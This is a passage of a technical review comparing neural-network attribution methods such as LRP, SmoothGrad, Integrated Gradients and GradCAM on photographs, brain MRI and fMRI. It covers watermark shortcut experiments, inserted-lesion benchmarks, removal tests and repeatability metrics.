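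If LRP and GradCAM still did better than SmoothGrad on the kitchen photographs and worse on the brain slices, that would strongly support the domain-mismatch hypothesis. The researchers could then shrink the target object in the photographs or lower its contrast, one change at a time, until the ranking flipped. If SmoothGrad did best on both, the original reversal would be due to the task, the training or the scoring.

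## Watermarks and artificial lesions: do maps follow visible edges?

One explanation for the reversal is visual salience, which is how strongly a structure stands out through contrast, edges or brightness, whatever the network's task. The main object in a photograph, such as a dog, is usually what stands out most, so a method that simply highlighted salient structures would score well on photographs. It would fail on brain scans whenever the network relied on a faint structure.

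An edge filter is a simple example of such a method. The Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. In a uniform area the result is 0. If a pixel and three of its neighbours have the value 0.5 and the fourth neighbour has 0.9, the result is 0.4. The filter needs no network, so an attribution map that looks like the filter's output gives a user little information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some attribution methods depend on neither the trained model nor the data-generating process, and compared them to edge detection for that reason.

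### A watermark with three roles

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one of the classes. The example became a standard argument that LRP can reveal what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods would highlight a watermark regardless of whether it was more common in one class.

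They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the collection. A pale, translucent logo with some text covers part of the picture in two of them:

- informative: the watermark is on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats
- uninformative: it is on 50 percent of each
- absent: no photograph has it

They trained small convolutional networks for each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

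| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row used the watermark, because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer went with dogs. The networks in the middle row did equally well on all three test sets. A map that shows what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark a much higher score in the top row than in the middle row.

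Clark and colleagues tested five methods with their default settings: Integrated Gradients, its randomised variant Gradient SHAP, LRP with the epsilon rule, LRP with the alpha-2-beta-1 rule, and Deconvolution, an older backward-pass method related to Guided Backpropagation. They mapped every test photograph twice, once with the watermark and once without it. For comparison, they also treated the Laplace filter's output and the raw photograph as maps.

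They took the absolute value of every score and divided the average score of a watermark pixel by the average score of all pixels:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image. The result, the relative importance on the watermark (RIW), is the RMA for the watermark divided by its chance level. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12 percent, so an RIW of 2 means that these pixels have 24 percent of the total score.

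The table gives the average RIW for the cat photographs. The dog photographs gave slightly lower values in the same pattern.

| Method | Watermark informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training | Same photographs without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
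| LRP, epsilon | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP, alpha-2-beta-1 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Raw photograph (no network) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Every method assigned disproportionate importance to the watermark, regardless of how the network was trained. Across all three kinds of network, the watermark's presence in the test photograph explained between 45 percent (Deconvolution) and 67 percent (LRP with the epsilon rule) of the variation in RIW. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

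Training explains more, 8 to 31 percent, if the comparison includes the networks that never saw a watermark. But the watermark scored highest in those networks, so a user who looked for bright spots to find learned shortcuts would suspect the networks that could not have learned to use the watermark.

### How much the training mattered

The figure of 3 percent makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. Shares of variation depend on squared differences, and half of the photographs in the comparison had no watermark, so training could hardly change their RIW. It is more direct to ask how much adding the watermark to a photograph raised the RIW. For LRP with alpha-2-beta-1, it raised the RIW of cat photographs by 1.10 in the informative networks and by 0.79 in the uninformative ones, a difference of 39 percent. For the other four methods the difference was 13 to 18 percent. (On dogs,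 it was 60 percent for Deconvolution.)

The maps therefore contain some information about what the networks learned, but a user normally has one network and nothing to compare it with. The RIW was 2.1 for networks that had learned a shortcut and 3.2 for networks that had not.

A high score on an uninformative watermark may also be faithful to the network. Networks trained without watermarks did worse when most of the dogs had one, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.90, so the watermark did change their outputs. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks may have used the watermark as a suppressor variable, to recover the appearance of the animal beneath it. Clark and colleagues judge a map by whether the highlighted features carry information about the class. Their main result shows that the five methods do poorly by that standard, but it doesn't establish how well the maps describe the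 networks.

### Brightness or edges

Another experiment by Clark and colleagues avoids this objection. They reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and trained new networks. The photographs contain the same information as before, and the Laplace filter gives the same result after taking absolute values. The new networks also performed as before. The performance of those trained with the informative watermark still fell from 0.92 to 0.78 when the watermark became uninformative, so they still relied on it.

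The maps still changed. Adding the watermark now lowered the RIW in all three kinds of network with Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule, and in two of the three with Integrated Gradients. A network's reliance on a watermark can't depend on whether white is coded as 1 or 0, so at least one of the two sets of maps is misleading.

The likely reason is that these methods multiply by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients does so when its reference is an image of zeros, and LRP's epsilon rule is close to Input × Gradient when $\varepsilon$ is small. A bright watermark pixel might have the value 0.9 in the usual encoding and 0.1 in the reversed one, so its score would fall to a ninth if the gradient stayed the same size.

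Deconvolution and LRP's alpha-2-beta-1 rule still gave the watermark extra importance under the reversed encoding, as the Laplace filter did. This suggests that these two methods respond more to edges than to brightness. Clark and colleagues conclude that brightness matters more across the methods as a whole.

Their second study changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles with colour encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the uninformative version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline version, they gave all photographs the same distribution of lightness. The networks trained on the informative version again learned the shortcut, and their AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer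 matched the class.

Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel a larger share of the score in brightened photographs and a smaller share in darkened ones, regardless of training. Multiplying by the input value would also produce this pattern. LRP's alpha-2-beta-1 rule was among the four, so it doesn't respond only to edges. However, its gap between bright and dark photographs was wider for the informative networks.

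Deconvolution was the exception. Its lightness scores rose for both darkened and brightened photographs, and only in the informative networks, as they should if the method detects learned shortcuts. The same method had shown no such ability in the watermark study, so success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next.

### What salience would do to a brain scan

Clark and colleagues used only photographs, so applying their result to the ranking reversal is an inference. If LRP's usual rules pull scores towards strong edges, its maps will highlight the dog in a photograph and the ventricles and brain stem in an MRI scan. The same behaviour would then count as a success when the target is the dog, but as a false positive when the target is the putamen, which fades into its surroundings.

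This fits well with part of the brain benchmark, in which Siegel and colleagues found that LRP did disproportionately well on large shapes such as the lateral ventricles, compared with the low-contrast deep structures. Two of the benchmark's four composite rule sets use alpha-2-beta-1, one of the two methods that kept following the watermark when the encoding changed.

LRP's epsilon rule followed the watermark as closely as any method in the standard encoding, yet Input × Gradient, a nearly identical method, did well on brains. A general attraction to salient structures therefore can't explain why some methods failed on brains and others succeeded. A narrower explanation is needed, namely that attraction to edges harms performance on brains more than attraction to brightness does. This could be because the brain benchmark centres the brightness values, so that a voxel's value is no longer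 simply its brightness, but nobody has tested this.

White matter lesions are a further difficulty because a method that follows salience should find these bright spots easily, but SmoothGrad located them best. In the other maps, some of the score may have gone to the dark ventricles next to many of the lesions instead.

The largest gap is that Clark and colleagues tested neither SmoothGrad nor GradCAM, the other two methods in the reversal. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, so the choice of encoding should affect it much less, but a network's gradient can still be large at edges. GradCAM's coarse maps don't trace edges at all, so salience in this sense is a poor explanation for its failure to find the putamen.

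Their networks also had only three convolutional layers, compared with about 50 layers in a ResNet-50. They measured scores only on the watermark, so they can't rule out that the cats and dogs often scored as high or higher. Even if so, they argue, a watermark with two or three times the average score would mislead a user.

### Artificial lesions in real scans

Researchers have also added salient objects to brain scans, though here the aim was to know exactly where a correct map should be bright. For *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (2024), Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues took two-dimensional slices from the T1-weighted scans of about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and placed three to five artificial lesions at random positions in each brain. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities and have slightly blurred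 borders.

The network has to decide whether the lesions in a slice are round or irregular. Oliveira and colleagues define roundness through compactness, which compares a lesion's area $A$ with that of a circle of the same perimeter $p$:

$$C = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

Round lesions had to have a compactness above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. For comparison, a circle has a compactness of 1 and a square 0.79. All the lesions in a slice were the same type.

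Oliveira and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network's training before the lesion task matters. One VGG-16 network started with ImageNet weights, and another had been trained to tell women's brain slices from men's. The researchers then retrained both on the lesion task to five depths, from only the block of layers nearest the image to the entire network, and kept the other layers frozen.

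They compared maps from Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, LRP, DeepLift, plain gradients, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. They scored the maps by relevance rank accuracy, with the lesions as the mask, and used only the 2,371 test slices that all the networks classified correctly.

All networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy except those with a single retrained block. The ImageNet networks were the more accurate ones, but that did not give them better maps:

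- With one or two retrained blocks, every method's maps were worse for the ImageNet networks than for the MRI networks.
- Deconvolution lost the most from ImageNet pretraining, and its maps often showed a regular grid over the whole brain. Guided Backpropagation also suffered somewhat.
- Across all networks, higher accuracy went with better maps. Among networks of similar accuracy, MRI pretraining gave better maps for every method.

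Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet networks still contain patterns for things like cats and dogs, and that these interfere when a method passes scores back through the layers. Adapting a network trained on photographs could therefore improve accuracy but worsen the maps. This can't explain the reversal, since Siegel and colleagues trained new weights on brain scans.

The quality of the maps also varied widely between slices. Even for accurate networks, the same method could produce a very good map for one slice and a very poor one for another. Most maps highlighted most of the lesions, but generally not all.

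### Edge filters as a baseline

Oliveira and colleagues scored three baselines on the same slices: the Laplace filter, the Sobel filter (which measures how steeply brightness changes) and maps from an untrained network. They present the scores as box plots and don't say in the text which attribution methods beat the filters. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, combine this benchmark with two others that use artificial patterns. They report that attribution methods can do worse than simple edge detectors, but don't say on which of the three benchmarks this happens.

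*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* shows more clearly when the filters work by testing them on two kinds of images. The first has shapes like Tetris pieces, with straight, sharp borders, on a background of noise. When the pieces could appear anywhere and the noise was smooth, the Sobel and Laplace filters did better than most attribution methods and at least as well as PatternLocal, the paper's new method. The second is a smaller version of the lesion data. In the two example slices shown, both filters failed to pick out the lesions, because the lesions have no clear edges and the brain around them has many.

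An edge filter thus went from one of the best methods to a failure when only the images changed. The filter never uses a network, so it can't have failed by misinterpreting one. This is the simplest case of the visual-salience explanation, and it shows that a method's rank can collapse between two sets of images for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. However, the evidence for the filter's failure is weak because it comes from only two example slices.

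The same result explains why every benchmark of this kind needs an edge filter as a baseline. If the filter scores as well as the attribution methods, the targets are so conspicuous that a high score proves little. Siegel and colleagues don't report such a baseline for the brain scans or the photographs. It would make their argument that LRP benefits from sharp outlines on ImageNet much easier to judge.

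### The same lesions on two backgrounds

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) placed the same artificial lesions on two types of background. Half of their images were brain MRI slices. The others showed Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that looks like clouds, cut to the outline of a brain. The lesions were two circles, each 10 pixels wide, in the upper half of a 140 by 192 pixel image. The network had to tell images with lesions from images without.

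Each set had 42,000 training images. The networks reached an average accuracy of 98.3 percent on the noise and 94.2 percent on the MRI slices. Budding and colleagues then scored eight methods on 200 images with lesions. They give the scores only as a chart, but describe the main differences:

| Method | Noise background | MRI background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Relatively high score | Relatively high score, sharper map |
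| LRP, basic rule | Lower score | High score, sharper map |
| PatternNet | Higher score | Lower score |
| PatternAttribution | Clearer map | Less clear map |
| Guided Backpropagation | Clearer map | Less clear map |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution use the statistics of the training data to separate signal from noise. PatternNet, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution largely reproduced the background instead of marking the lesions. Budding and colleagues suggest that these methods are sensitive to simple visual features, which is close to the salience explanation.

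The ranking of the methods changed even though the task and the lesions stayed the same. Differences in the networks' accuracy can't fully explain this, because LRP's basic rule did better on the MRI slices, where accuracy was lower. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the background far better than a comparison between ImageNet and UK Biobank, which also differ in task, training and scoring.

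Budding and colleagues' results agree with the brain benchmark where the two overlap. Plain gradients and LRP's basic rule did well on MRI in both, if SmoothGrad counts as a smoother gradient and Input × Gradient as the basic rule. The ranking shifted but did not reverse. Budding and colleagues did not test GradCAM or composite rule sets, so their results don't show how those methods rank. Plain gradients and the basic rule also marked lesions in some images that had none, mostly on the MRI background. The scores don't reflect this error because they come only from images with lesions.

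### The case for and against inserted lesions

Siegel and colleagues count both lesion studies among those limited by small scale or unrealistic changes to the images. Inserting lesions also changes the task, since doctors don't need to sort round lesions from irregular ones. Oliveira and colleagues concede that this distinction has no direct physiological basis. They chose it because classifying images as "healthy" or "lesioned" would leave the healthy class without an obvious mask.

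Roundness is a property of a lesion's outline, so a network can solve the task from the borders alone. A map that follows edges may then correctly show what the network uses, which makes the data a poor test of whether methods follow edges too much.

All lesions in a slice are of one type, so a network may also need only one of them. Suppose a slice has four lesions of equal size and the network relies on one. In a faithful map, that lesion fills a quarter of the top places and pixels with much lower scores fill the rest, so the map's overall score could be as low as 0.25. Most maps missed some lesions, perhaps partly because the networks ignored them.

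Based on their watermark study, Clark and colleagues also object that artificial lesions tend to stand out, so they may inflate the scores of methods that favour anything conspicuous. The group calls for benchmarks in which the informative feature blends into its surroundings. The corrected regional measures of Siegel and colleagues come closer to this, since a caudate slightly larger than expected doesn't stand out.

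Inserted lesions give an exact mask for each image. Oliveira and colleagues avoid outlines drawn by experts, who can overlook a real sign of disease or mark a false one. An attribution method would then be penalized for correctly disagreeing with the expert. They note that medical opinion also changes, and cite the dispute over how protein plaques contribute to dementia. Random placement also rules out the proxy features that made the raw regional measures unusable. It does not remove suppressor variables, since the tissue around a lesion can help a network estimate the tissue beneath it.

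The researcher also controls what the network must rely on, as Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) did with simulated images in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. Leading methods did reasonably well on average when the network's reasoning was simple, but still failed in some cases.

For tests on real disease, *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) offers a compromise. The study trained the network on unedited scans and, in test scans from ten patients, moved a real lesion to a part of the white matter that had none. Any trace of editing could therefore affect only the test.

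Researchers who controlled the lesions could also test the salience explanation directly. Oliveira and colleagues set the whiteness of their lesions with a single number, which they kept at 0.5. Researchers could lower it in steps, from lesions brighter than anything else in the slice to lesions fainter than the edges of the ventricles, and train a new network at each step. They would have to include SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LRP's composite rule sets, and use a task that doesn't depend on outlines. If LRP led on the bright lesions and SmoothGrad on the faint ones, salience alone could produce a reversal within a single image domain.

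## Brain-imaging studies that scored the methods in other ways

The UK Biobank benchmark scored each map against a region that had to contain the signal. Most other comparisons on brain scans had no such region. Researchers instead compared the maps with a standard statistical analysis, deleted the highlighted voxels, or retrained the network and checked whether the maps stayed the same. The ranking of the methods depends on which of these tests they chose.

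### Maps of brain activity, scored twice

*Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022) tested nine attribution methods on functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The networks received a map of a person's brain activity during one trial and had to identify what the person was doing or feeling. In the motor dataset, 44 people moved their fingers, toes or tongue. In the working memory dataset, 44 people looked at pictures of body parts, faces, places or tools. In the third dataset, 58 people felt heat on the forearm or looked at a photograph of an ex-partner.

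The networks had only three or four convolutional layers. Thomas and colleagues trained ten of them for each dataset, with different random starts, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. Average accuracy was 95.6 percent for the movements, 84.5 percent for the pictures and 89.0 percent for heat and rejection.

To measure plausibility, they made a standard brain map for each mental state with a general linear model, which tests each voxel separately for a difference in activity between that state and the others. They then measured the mutual information between this map and the attribution maps, which is how much a voxel's value in one map reveals about its value in the other. An ordinary correlation would miss some relationships. For example, if three voxels have activity of −2, 0 and 2 and attribution scores of 4, 0 and 4, the activity fully determines the scores, but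 the correlation is 0.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM matched the group's brain maps best. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad came next, ahead of LRP, DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient.

Thomas and colleagues tested faithfulness by setting growing shares of the highest-scoring voxels to zero, up to half the image, and recording the share at which the network's accuracy first fell to chance. The order flipped on this test, with accuracy falling to chance at a smaller share for LRP, DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient than for SmoothGrad, plain gradients and the two guided methods.

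| Method | Match with brain maps (fMRI) | Faithfulness in the removal test (fMRI) | UK Biobank benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Higher | Lower | Good |
| Input × Gradient | Lower | Higher | Good |
| DeepLift | Lower | Higher | Good |
| LRP, composite rules | Lower | Higher | Poor |

The order in both fMRI columns differs from the benchmark's. On plausibility, SmoothGrad beats LRP, as it does in the benchmark, but here Input × Gradient and DeepLift fall behind SmoothGrad too. On removal, LRP does well, as do the methods that did well in the benchmark, except SmoothGrad.

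This table includes two different versions of LRP. Thomas and colleagues used the basic rule in the output layer and the gamma rule, with gamma at 0.25, in the convolutional layers. The gamma rule favours positive contributions less strongly than the z-plus rule. Their networks also had only three or four layers, compared with 50 in the benchmark's network, so the maps were less likely to converge on one pattern. LRP's good result on fMRI is therefore compatible with its bad result on UK Biobank.

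### How a faithful map can be implausible

Thomas and colleagues attribute the conflict to redundancy. In fMRI, activity in neighbouring voxels rises and falls together, so a small part of an active cluster can be enough to identify the state. For example, if moving the tongue activates a cluster of 1,000 voxels and the network relies on only 100 of them, a faithful attribution map highlights those 100, while the standard brain map shows all 1,000. Comparing the two penalises the attribution map for omitting the other 900, even though it describes the network correctly.

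This explains why a faithful map can look incomplete, but not why a gradient map should look more complete, because a voxel that the network ignores has a gradient of zero. Thomas and colleagues argue that gradients pick out a broader set of voxels, including those that contributed little to the decision in a given trial but would still affect it if their activity changed. Noise may also contribute, because a single voxel's activity in a single trial is very noisy, and Input × Gradient multiplies the voxel's gradient by that activity, whereas SmoothGrad does not.

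The removal test also favours some methods by construction. Take a network that simply computes

$$f = 1\cdot x_A + 2\cdot x_B + 3\cdot x_C$$

with $x_A = 3$, $x_B = 0.1$ and $x_C = -1$, so that the output is 0.2. Ranked by the size of the gradient, C comes first, and setting it to zero raises the output to 3.2. Input × Gradient gives scores of 3, 0.2 and −3, so A comes first, and setting it to zero lowers the output to −2.8. For a linear network, the Input × Gradient score is exactly the amount by which the output falls when someone sets that voxel to zero. Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LRP are close relatives of this calculation.

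If Thomas and colleagues had instead raised each voxel's activity by a small fixed amount, gradients would have predicted the effect exactly. The two groups of methods measure different things. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease (AD), says LRP addresses the question "What speaks for AD in this particular subject?", whereas Guided Backpropagation measures how susceptible the output is to small changes in the scan. The removal test is much closer to LRP's question.

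Zero is also a more sensible comparison in these data than in a structural scan. Thomas and colleagues estimated activity relative to periods when people only looked at a fixation cross, so zero roughly means "no different from rest". Methods that compare with zero may therefore suit fMRI better. The usual objection to removal tests still applies, since no training map had half its voxels at zero.

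SmoothGrad also differed between the two studies. Thomas and colleagues averaged the absolute gradients of 50 noisy copies, while the usual formula averages the signed gradients. If a voxel's gradient alternates between 1 and −1 across the copies, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. The fMRI version therefore doesn't cancel this kind of noise, which could have made it somewhat less faithful.

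Based on their results, Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLift and Integrated Gradients for understanding a network, and gradient methods for studying how mental states relate to brain activity. The second recommendation is hard to defend. Standard brain maps already show which voxels go with which state, so an attribution map chosen because it agrees with them adds little. They also advise researchers to compare any attribution map with a standard analysis, and to consider simpler models when there are only a few states and at most about a hundred people.

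### When the network changes and the map does not

Thomas and colleagues also ran two sanity checks, which compare a trained network's maps with those of a network that has learned nothing useful. In one check, the comparison network had random weights. In the other, they trained it on shuffled labels for 2,000 rounds, by which point it had memorised the labels of 85 to 99 percent of the training trials but did no better than chance on new ones. A method that depends on what the network has learned should give clearly different maps for the trained and comparison networks.

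Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and a variant of DeepLift with many reference images did best in both checks, with DeepLift and Integrated Gradients close behind. SmoothGrad was among the better methods only in the check with shuffled labels. LRP and Input × Gradient were not among the better methods in either check, although both had done well in the removal test. One likely reason is that their scores include the input's values, which stay the same when the weights change.

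Guided Backpropagation's success is surprising because Adebayo and colleagues found that, on photographs, its maps barely changed when they randomised a network's upper layers. The fMRI networks have few upper layers, so network depth may matter here as much as the type of image.

### What RMA measures with each kind of mask

The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility would have been smaller if Thomas and colleagues had used RMA. In the tongue example, a map with its whole score on 100 of the 1,000 active voxels has an RMA of 1. Measures that reward coverage treat the same map harshly. One of these is the Dice score, which compares a highlighted area $H$ with a reference area $M$:

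$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|}$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of voxels in $H$. The map in the example gets $2 \times 100 / (100 + 1{,}000)$, or 0.18.

Whether RMA measures faithfulness depends on how reliable the mask is. With the corrected regional measures of Siegel and colleagues, the mask is reliable except for the problem of suppressor variables. Even then, RMA tests faithfulness only by region and can't show whether a map picks out the right voxels within a region such as the caudate.

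If the mask comes from earlier research, RMA measures plausibility. Suppose a dementia network takes 70 percent of its evidence from the ventricles and 30 percent from the hippocampus, and the mask contains only the hippocampus. A faithful map gets an RMA of 0.3, while a map that always highlights only the hippocampus, whatever the network does, gets 1.

SmoothGrad did well on both kinds of target in UK Biobank, so plausibility alone doesn't explain its success there. The main evidence against its faithfulness is the removal test, which tends to favour its competitors. Input × Gradient and DeepLift have the better overall record on faithfulness, since they did well both with secure masks and in the removal test.

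### Alzheimer's maps against 77 earlier studies

Structural MRI offers a closer comparison with the benchmark. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, used scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large public collection. They trained networks to distinguish 250 patients from 252 healthy people and kept the most accurate design (87 percent). Their reference was a meta-analysis of 77 studies that tested, voxel by voxel, where patients have less brain tissue. These studies covered 3,817 people and reported 773 affected locations.

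Wang and colleagues averaged the 502 attribution maps from each method and compared the result with the meta-analysis. They tried the unsmoothed map and 16 strengths of smoothing, each with 50 cutoffs, and reported the highest of the 850 Dice scores. They also ran a test with a known answer, using 10,000 artificial scans. They brightened the hippocampus by a random amount in half of the scans, added heavy noise to all of them, and trained small networks to find the altered ones. They did this once with copies of a single brain and once with 250 different brains.

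| Method | Alzheimer's disease | Altered hippocampus, one brain | Altered hippocampus, 250 brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.540 | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| LRP | 0.502 | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 0.479 | 0.694 | 0.744 |

Integrated Gradients came first each time, though its lead over Guided GradCAM on the real patients is only 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with Thomas and colleagues, who found that Guided GradCAM matched known brain patterns clearly better than Integrated Gradients. The trade-off they found in fMRI may not apply in the same form to structural scans. Another possibility is that averaging over 502 people and smoothing the result removes most of the noise that degrades single Integrated Gradients maps.

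LRP was the weakest of the three attribution methods on patients, and its map was the noisiest and highlighted the most regions. That fits the benchmark, but the gap is small. Wang and colleagues had also removed one likely problem by cutting out the white matter and the ventricles before training, so LRP couldn't highlight the ventricles, whose borders it favours. They used the alpha-beta rule with beta at 0.5, which gives negative contributions less weight than alpha-2-beta-1 does. They did not test SmoothGrad, or GradCAM on its own.

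Choosing the best of 850 scores against the same reference raises every method's result, and probably helps scattered maps most because smoothing improves them most. The best smoothing raised the linear classifier's Dice score by more than 0.3 and the attribution methods' scores by at most 0.19.

Siegel and colleagues write that up to half of model explanations in real-world settings may reflect spurious associations, citing a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues that is probably the journal version of this study. If the figure comes from the Dice scores of about 0.5, those scores don't support it. A highlighted voxel outside the meta-analysis map could be a proxy feature or an artefact of the method, but it could also be a real sign of disease that the earlier studies missed, or a result of different smoothing.

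Agreement in location also does not show what the network detected there. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) points out that attribution maps do not reveal which biological features the highlighted voxels represent. A score on the hippocampus could reflect shrinkage, altered brightness, or the fluid that fills the space around it.

### LRP maps of dementia with a control

A high plausibility score means little without knowing what an irrelevant map would score. Researchers made this comparison for LRP, using networks trained on 854 dementia patients and 854 controls matched for age, sex and scanning site. They applied a composite rule set and kept only the scores that counted towards dementia. The average LRP map correlated at 0.64 with a meta-analysis map of dementia.

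They then made three kinds of LRP maps that should contain no information about dementia, using a network that distinguishes men from women, randomised images, and random weights. Their correlations with the same meta-analysis ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. An LRP map unrelated to dementia can thus reach nearly two thirds of the real map's correlation, presumably because both follow the anatomy that all brains share.

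When the researchers blanked the regions with the highest scores in the real maps step by step, the dementia prediction fell by an average of 0.231, compared with 0.009 or less for the control maps. Adding features of the real maps to the network's output also slightly improved prognosis. Among 1,138 people with mild cognitive impairment, it raised the AUROC for predicting who would develop dementia within five years from 0.889 to 0.903.

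These results are evidence against dismissing LRP on brain scans altogether. But a map can pass such tests and still have the false positives seen in the UK Biobank benchmark, because blanking the right regions lowers the prediction even if the map also highlights some wrong ones. The results also don't affect the ranking, since LRP was the only method tested.

### Repeating the training

Retraining a network from a different random start usually changes its maps. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that 62 of 75 studies did not check whether their explanations were robust to this or any other change, and that removing the skull from the scans often alters the maps.

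In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained ten networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease, with identical settings but different random starts. They used 969 ADNI scans from 344 people. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients and controls, ranged from 83 to 90 percent. They compared the average maps from the ten networks directly and by listing the ten highest-scoring brain regions in each.

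They ranked the regions in three ways: by total score, by average score per voxel, and by the total score in patients divided by the total score in healthy controls. The table shows the average number of top-ten regions that two runs shared. Occlusion, the last method, slides a blank patch over the scan and records how the output changes.

| Method | Distance between patients' average maps | Shared regions, total score | Shared regions, score per voxel | Shared regions, patients relative to controls |
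|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 2,241 | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2,930 | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Input × Gradient | 3,102 | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| Occlusion | 25,553 | 85% | 74% | 68% |

The averages appear to include each run's perfect agreement with itself. All twelve could be averages over a full ten-by-ten grid of runs, but most could not be averages over only the 45 pairs of different runs. Removing the self-comparisons lowers the smallest value from 46 to 40 percent and LRP's last value from 78 to 76 percent, but the order stays the same.

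LRP was the most repeatable method on almost every measure, though for healthy people the average maps from Guided Backpropagation were slightly closer together. Input × Gradient shared the fewest regions. Six years later, the UK Biobank benchmark, which had Kerstin Ritter as one of its senior authors, ranked Input × Gradient above LRP.

The 97 percent figure is weak evidence of repeatability, because large regions such as the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum collect the highest totals by having more voxels. A map with the same score everywhere would rank the regions by volume, so its top ten would be the same in every run. Dividing by the controls' scores is a better test, because it removes most of what patients and healthy people have in common. Every method became less repeatable when Eitel and Ritter did this, though they suggest that low scores in the controls' maps may also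 have made the ratio unreliable.

### A case for stability as the main criterion

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis* in June, makes a much stronger claim for repeatability. The study applied eight attribution methods to scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, using two prediction tasks and several network designs, and compared seven metrics for judging the resulting maps. It checked each metric against three kinds of clinical evidence: voxel-by-voxel comparisons of brain tissue, associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' ratings.

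Many of the common metrics barely correlated with this evidence, and several depended more on the network's design than on the quality of the explanation. Only the robustness score did well throughout. It measures how stable a method's maps are when the network starts training from different random weights.

This finding is about metrics and does not by itself rank any attribution method first. If repeatability is the best guide to quality, the results of Eitel and Ritter favour LRP over Input × Gradient, while the benchmark with secure masks favours the reverse. At least part of the explanation is that all three kinds of clinical evidence in the study measure plausibility. They can show that stable maps tend to highlight regions doctors expect, but not that the networks used those regions.

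### Can a map be stably wrong?

Repeatability can't distinguish a pattern that all networks use from an error that a method makes every time. To see this, split the map from training run $r$ into three unrelated parts:

$$A_r = S + B + E_r$$

Here $S$ is what all the networks really use, $B$ is an error that the method repeats in every run, such as a preference for strong borders, and $E_r$ is whatever changes from run to run. The correlation between the maps from two runs is then

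$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that part across voxels. A method with variances of 1 for $S$, 0 for $B$ and 1 for $E$ has a repeatability of 0.50, and its maps correlate with the truth at 0.71. If another method has the same $S$ and $E$ but a variance of 8 for $B$, its repeatability rises to 0.90, while its correlation with the truth falls to 0.32. An edge filter, whose output retraining can't change, would get a perfect robustness score.

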